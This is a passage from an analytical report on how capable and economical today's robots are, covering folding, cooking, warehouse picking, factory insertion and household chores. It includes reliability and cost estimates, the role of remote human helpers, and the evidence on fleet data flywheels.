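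Furniture assembly was much further from use. In the closest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley positioned one type of plank while a person did all the screwing, and the last plank had special handles. No robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a PC. One robot had inserted four types of connector with 100% success, but it took 27 seconds for each insertion, and the connectors were rigid.

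Rivière and Denain conclude that the main obstacle is transferring skills to new situations, not speed. Most demonstrations show a robot that its developers trained for one task in one setting, and few test it with new objects or in new places. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day, and a slow household robot can finish while its owner is out.

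This is convincing for homes but less so for factories. A robot that is five times slower than a person does only four hours' worth of human work in a 20-hour day. In the earlier cost example, a robot that rarely needed help cost $8.50 an hour, so it would beat a $30 wage only if it were less than about 3.5 times slower than a person. Most of the range Rivière and Denain report is slower than that.

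How well a robot's skills transfer to new places depends on both its data and its software. A robot may fail in a new kitchen because its training data covered too few kitchens or because its software learned too little from them. The robot's body is a less likely reason, since the same arm often works well in the kitchen where it trained. Poor transfer therefore suggests that hardware isn't the limit for many tasks, but it doesn't show whether the limit is data or software.

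Another weakness is that Rivière and Denain sometimes infer that a robot is highly reliable from how long it has been in use. A company can keep an unreliable robot in use by paying people to help it.

### What has changed since February

Robots have improved quickly at several of these tasks. Figure's humanoid sorted packages about four times slower than an average worker in the demonstration that Rivière and Denain assessed, but a Figure robot almost matched a person's speed in a later ten-hour race. Another robot learned to plug in an Ethernet cable faster than its human teachers, though the socket was in the open rather than inside a cramped case.

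Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, announced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), is much better than its predecessor at several everyday movements. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports that success rose from 0 to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 29 to 75% at taking a mug off a hook and putting it on a table, and from 0 to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Because the robot still fails at sweeping about half the time, it can't yet clean a kitchen on its own.

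The evidence on folding and tidying has also improved since February. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded shirts with a type of arm it had no folding data for, a form of transfer Rivière and Denain had not seen. According to the newsletter Superhuman AI, Figure's humanoid can now tidy a living room by itself, but a video of one room doesn't show how often it succeeds.

Cooking has advanced less. π0.7 cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer after a person coached it through the steps, which is far from learning new recipes from a few examples. Furniture assembly is probably still at the earliest stage, since robots in *RoboColosseum* succeeded at only 0.4% of the tasks operators considered hardest.

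AI models also still struggle to apply what they have learned to difficult new tasks. In July, Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* noted that they still couldn't do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training. General AI models now do some tasks without it, but their success rates are low in unprepared places.

### Robots in warehouses

Amazon's Vulcan shows what a robot can do when it doesn't have to adapt to new surroundings. It is a fixed arm that picks items from storage units and stows them in compartments. It handles books, bottles and fragile items such as bags of sweets at close to human speed. In the rare cases when it can't handle an item, a person takes over.

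Rivière and Denain give no success rate for Vulcan, but roboticists told them that similar warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. If these figures leave out items that the robots pass to a person, they overstate how much of the job the robots can do.

The variety of items probably limits Vulcan most, which would mean it lacks either data on rare objects or software that can cope without such data. In *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival*, an opinion piece in Automation World, Ajay Kulkarni of the data company Tiger Data similarly writes that no robot can pick a warehouse's whole range of products well enough to replace a person. He adds that robots have spread quickly in narrower jobs such as moving pallets. He also blames robot hands, which break and are hard to calibrate, so hardware may account for some of the items that robots can't pick.

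Robots are more expensive to use on varied items, even when they can handle them. By one industry estimate, ten robots that sort parcels do the work of 23 people, and each pick becomes cheaper than a person's after about a year. For mixed online orders, 11 robots do the work of only nine people and take three and a half years to break even. Each robot does almost two thirds less work on mixed orders than on parcels, which makes its purchase price much harder to recover.

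Ambi's parcel sorters have the simpler of these jobs. Goldberg reports that they have sorted over 100 million packages and work fully autonomously, but drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. He gives no speed, but the company's 22 years of data come to about 193,000 hours, which implies roughly 520 packages an hour per machine, or one every seven seconds. At three drops an hour, about 99.4% of packages would be sorted without a drop.

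Parcel-handling robots work well enough for customers to use them, because a dropped parcel usually costs little. Their likely limit is unusual packages, but the published figures don't show whether the robots drop these because the controller chooses a bad grip or because the gripper can't hold them. More data of the same kind has not eliminated the problem.

### Robots in factories

The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs. According to Rivière and Denain, it claims the robots are 99% reliable and work at human speed. This is more impressive than the laboratory result with rigid connectors, because the cables on these connectors twist and sag.

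A 1% failure rate could still be a problem on a production line. If a pack had ten connectors, about one pack in ten would have a failed insertion, unless the robot detected the failure and tried again. CATL's robots probably fail mainly when a cable hangs in an unusual way, in which case the limit would be data on rare cases or control software. But this is a guess based on experiments on precise insertion, since CATL has published no details of failures, human help or wear.

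In a November 2026 trial at Mercedes-Benz, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 took metal parts from randomly filled bins and put them into trays in the order the cars needed them, on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. One Google DeepMind model kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but Abel (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* that people do this job almost without error.

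The effect of a 4% failure rate depends on what counts as an attempt. If each attempt is a whole tray and the line builds one car a minute, a tray is wrong every 25 minutes on average. If each attempt is a single part and a tray holds ten, about a third of trays contain a mistake. A person or camera would have to check the trays, which would reduce the saving.

凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the companies did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line moved. With 50 attempts, a measured rate of 96% would be compatible with a true rate from 86% to 99.5%. With 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

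The evidence suggests that software and data for this job limited the robot more than its body did. Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apptronik, said that a few weeks of post-training improved the model a lot and that it lost little performance on the real production line. Google also used another of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, to build simulated copies of workplaces and generate thousands of practice attempts. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the same model analysed failures to speed up improvements. But a short trial can't show how long Apollo 2's five-fingered hands, which have 22 degrees of freedom, would last in a factory.

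Other humanoids have done paid work, but few figures are available. Agility's humanoid Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates for the logistics company GXO, which pays for the robots as a service, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*. A person moving three crates a minute would need about 14 weeks of full-time work to move as many. The total is weak evidence of speed or reliability without the robots' working hours and the number of times people stepped in.

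GXO also plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids over four years if trials succeed (Robotics and Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). This condition suggests that GXO is more worried about whether the robots will work well enough than about whether Apptronik can build them, though most customers would probably insist on trials anyway. GXO will pay for a service rather than buy the robots, so the purchase price is less of an obstacle and Apptronik has a strong reason to prevent breakdowns.

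Volvo is at an earlier stage. Guyot (2026), in *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes*, reports that humanoids from Hexagon have begun training at Volvo's Belgian plant, where Volvo wants to use them in production from mid-2027. Some of the time before then may go into safety checks and connecting the robots to other machines. Still, a new factory job currently takes preparation that a robot that transferred its skills well to new tasks would mostly not need.

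### Robots in laundries and homes

Dyna Robotics has some of the most detailed figures for a robot that handles soft objects. Rivière and Denain report that the company's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, at about 60% of human speed and with 99.4% success. About five napkins were badly folded, but nobody had to step in because a bad fold didn't stop the robot. In commercial use, Dyna's robot folded more than 200,000 towels in three months for ten clients, and 99% passed the quality check.

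If the other 1% needed refolding, a person would have had to refold about 2,000 towels. At a minute each, that is 33 hours in three months, which a laundry's staff can easily handle. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for a robot that carried glasses. Reliability is therefore not the main limit on folding towels. Speed still matters, and the business can't expand to mixed clothing until the controller can handle more variety. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts, but only 75% with harder items such as jeans.

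Homes are much harder. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids finished 56% of their household trials in unfamiliar homes, and that Stanford's AI Index found robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. The two results come from different tasks and robots, so they aren't evidence that Figure's robot is unusually good. Figure also had an interest in choosing tasks that suited its robot. In both cases, the robots failed too often to be left unsupervised.

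Home robots are probably limited more by their abilities than by their price. Rivière and Denain expect a large market for a $20,000 robot that folds laundry and cleans with over 90% reliability. For a household that pays a cleaner $175 a week, such a robot would pay for itself in a little over two years. The company 1X already offers its humanoid Neo for $20,000, but no existing robot can do those chores that reliably.

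Limited memory is one reason for the failures. A robot carrying a plate from the dining table to the dishwasher has to remember where the dishwasher is when its camera can't see it. Canberk, a developer, told WFTV that many robot foundation models work well over short periods but have too little memory for jobs that span several rooms. His team addresses this with 3D scans of more than 500 homes and over 10,000 hours of navigation data. If he is right, more recordings of hands at work would not solve this problem, because the software has to store and use a map.

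### Simpler sites and human helpers

Companies often change the workplace instead of improving the robot. Vulcan works in an area without people, so the rules for working safely around them matter less. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Staples Canada went further and replaced the conveyors in its largest warehouse with robots. These changes make up for controllers that transfer poorly to new places, since a controller that works in only one place is good enough if that place stays the same.

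Changing a site to suit robots costs money, and only a large operation can spread that cost over enough work. A family won't rebuild its kitchen for a robot. This may explain why warehouses have had robots for years while homes still have few that do more than clean floors. Success in a warehouse is also an unreliable way to judge a controller, because part of that success comes from the building's design.

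Human helpers make up for rare failures. Waymo's taxis drive themselves, but people log in remotely to guide them through unfamiliar situations. Boston Dynamics has several thousand four-legged Spot robots at work on inspections. According to Kulkarni, a Spot that runs into an obstruction stops, records it and alerts a person. Loki Robotics says its one-armed cleaning robot has worked eight-hour shifts in offices and campuses for over six months, but many unusual situations required teleoperation. Remote help can't make up for every limit, because a one-armed robot can't tie a rubbish bag even when a person is controlling it.

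Remote helpers are more efficient than local ones because robots at many sites can share them. Suppose each robot needs help three times per hour of operation, at random moments, for two minutes on average. Even if help always arrived immediately, an average of 9% of the robots would be standing still. With ten robots and one helper at a site, some robots have to wait because calls overlap, and about 21% stand still. If ten such sites share ten remote helpers, the figure falls to about 12% without any improvement in the robots.

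A helper can be remote only if the robot can stop safely and wait. A driverless taxi can pull over and an inspection robot can stand still, but a robot carrying a hot pan has fewer options. Someone also has to be on site to pick up things the robot drops out of its reach or to replace a broken finger.

### Whether working robots improve themselves

Goldberg's remedy for the data shortage depends on a "data flywheel", in which working robots learn from their own recordings. He says this has improved Waymo's taxis and Ambi's sorters and helped them learn related skills, but he gives no before-and-after success rates.

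Ambi's numbers show that a working fleet can supply data on rare failures, which laboratories lack. At three drops an hour, 22 years of operation would include nearly 600,000 drops. A laboratory that ran 1,000 tests on a robot with the same failure rate would see about six. If Ambi recorded the moments before each drop, it could learn which packages and grips lead to drops.

But robots produce fewer useful failures as they improve. A problem that occurs with one package in a million would have appeared only about 100 times in Ambi's history. If Ambi's machines still drop a few packages an hour after 100 million attempts, either recordings alone don't fix the remaining failures or the company has chosen to use its improvements for speed. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

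Experiments give better evidence than company deployments that robots can learn from a fleet's data, because researchers can hold the rest of the system fixed. At a company, engineers also change the gripper, cameras and software over the years, so better performance may not come from the data. In the 96-robot study, the robots' own practice produced large gains. In a project called CLIFT, researchers turned failures of deployed robots into new training examples for a small Google model, and after two rounds they reported near-perfect performance on several precise tasks.

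There is less evidence that skills carry over to new tasks. Goldberg's examples are merging onto a highway for Waymo and stacking packages for Ambi. Merging is a modest change from city driving because it uses the same car, sensors and controls. Stacking differs more from sorting because the robot has to plan where each package will go and keep the pile stable. Ambi now has stacking machines, which shows that the company could move to a new task, but not how much the sorting data helped. To find out, Ambi could train one stacking controller with the sorting data and another without it, then compare how many stacking examples each needs. Both companies also rely on conventional engineering, which may have carried over more easily than the learned skills.

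Human helpers can make the recordings more valuable, because steering a robot out of trouble produces the kind of correction that the DAgger method uses. If 1,000 robots each worked 4,000 hours a year and needed two minutes of remote steering per hour, they would produce about 133,000 hours of corrections a year. At $30 an hour, the labour would cost $4 million, which the company would have to pay anyway to keep the robots working.

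Even so, working robots mostly record jobs that robots can already do. Skild AI has raised about $1.4 billion to build one model for any robot, but according to Kulkarni, it earns almost all its money from narrow jobs such as security and inspection. Its customers' sites may therefore not supply the variety of data that its model needs.

Apptronik collects training data separately from its customers' work. *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a site in Austin, Texas, that the company opened to record this data with its humanoids. Apptronik would have much less reason to run a building that large if paid work already supplied enough varied data.
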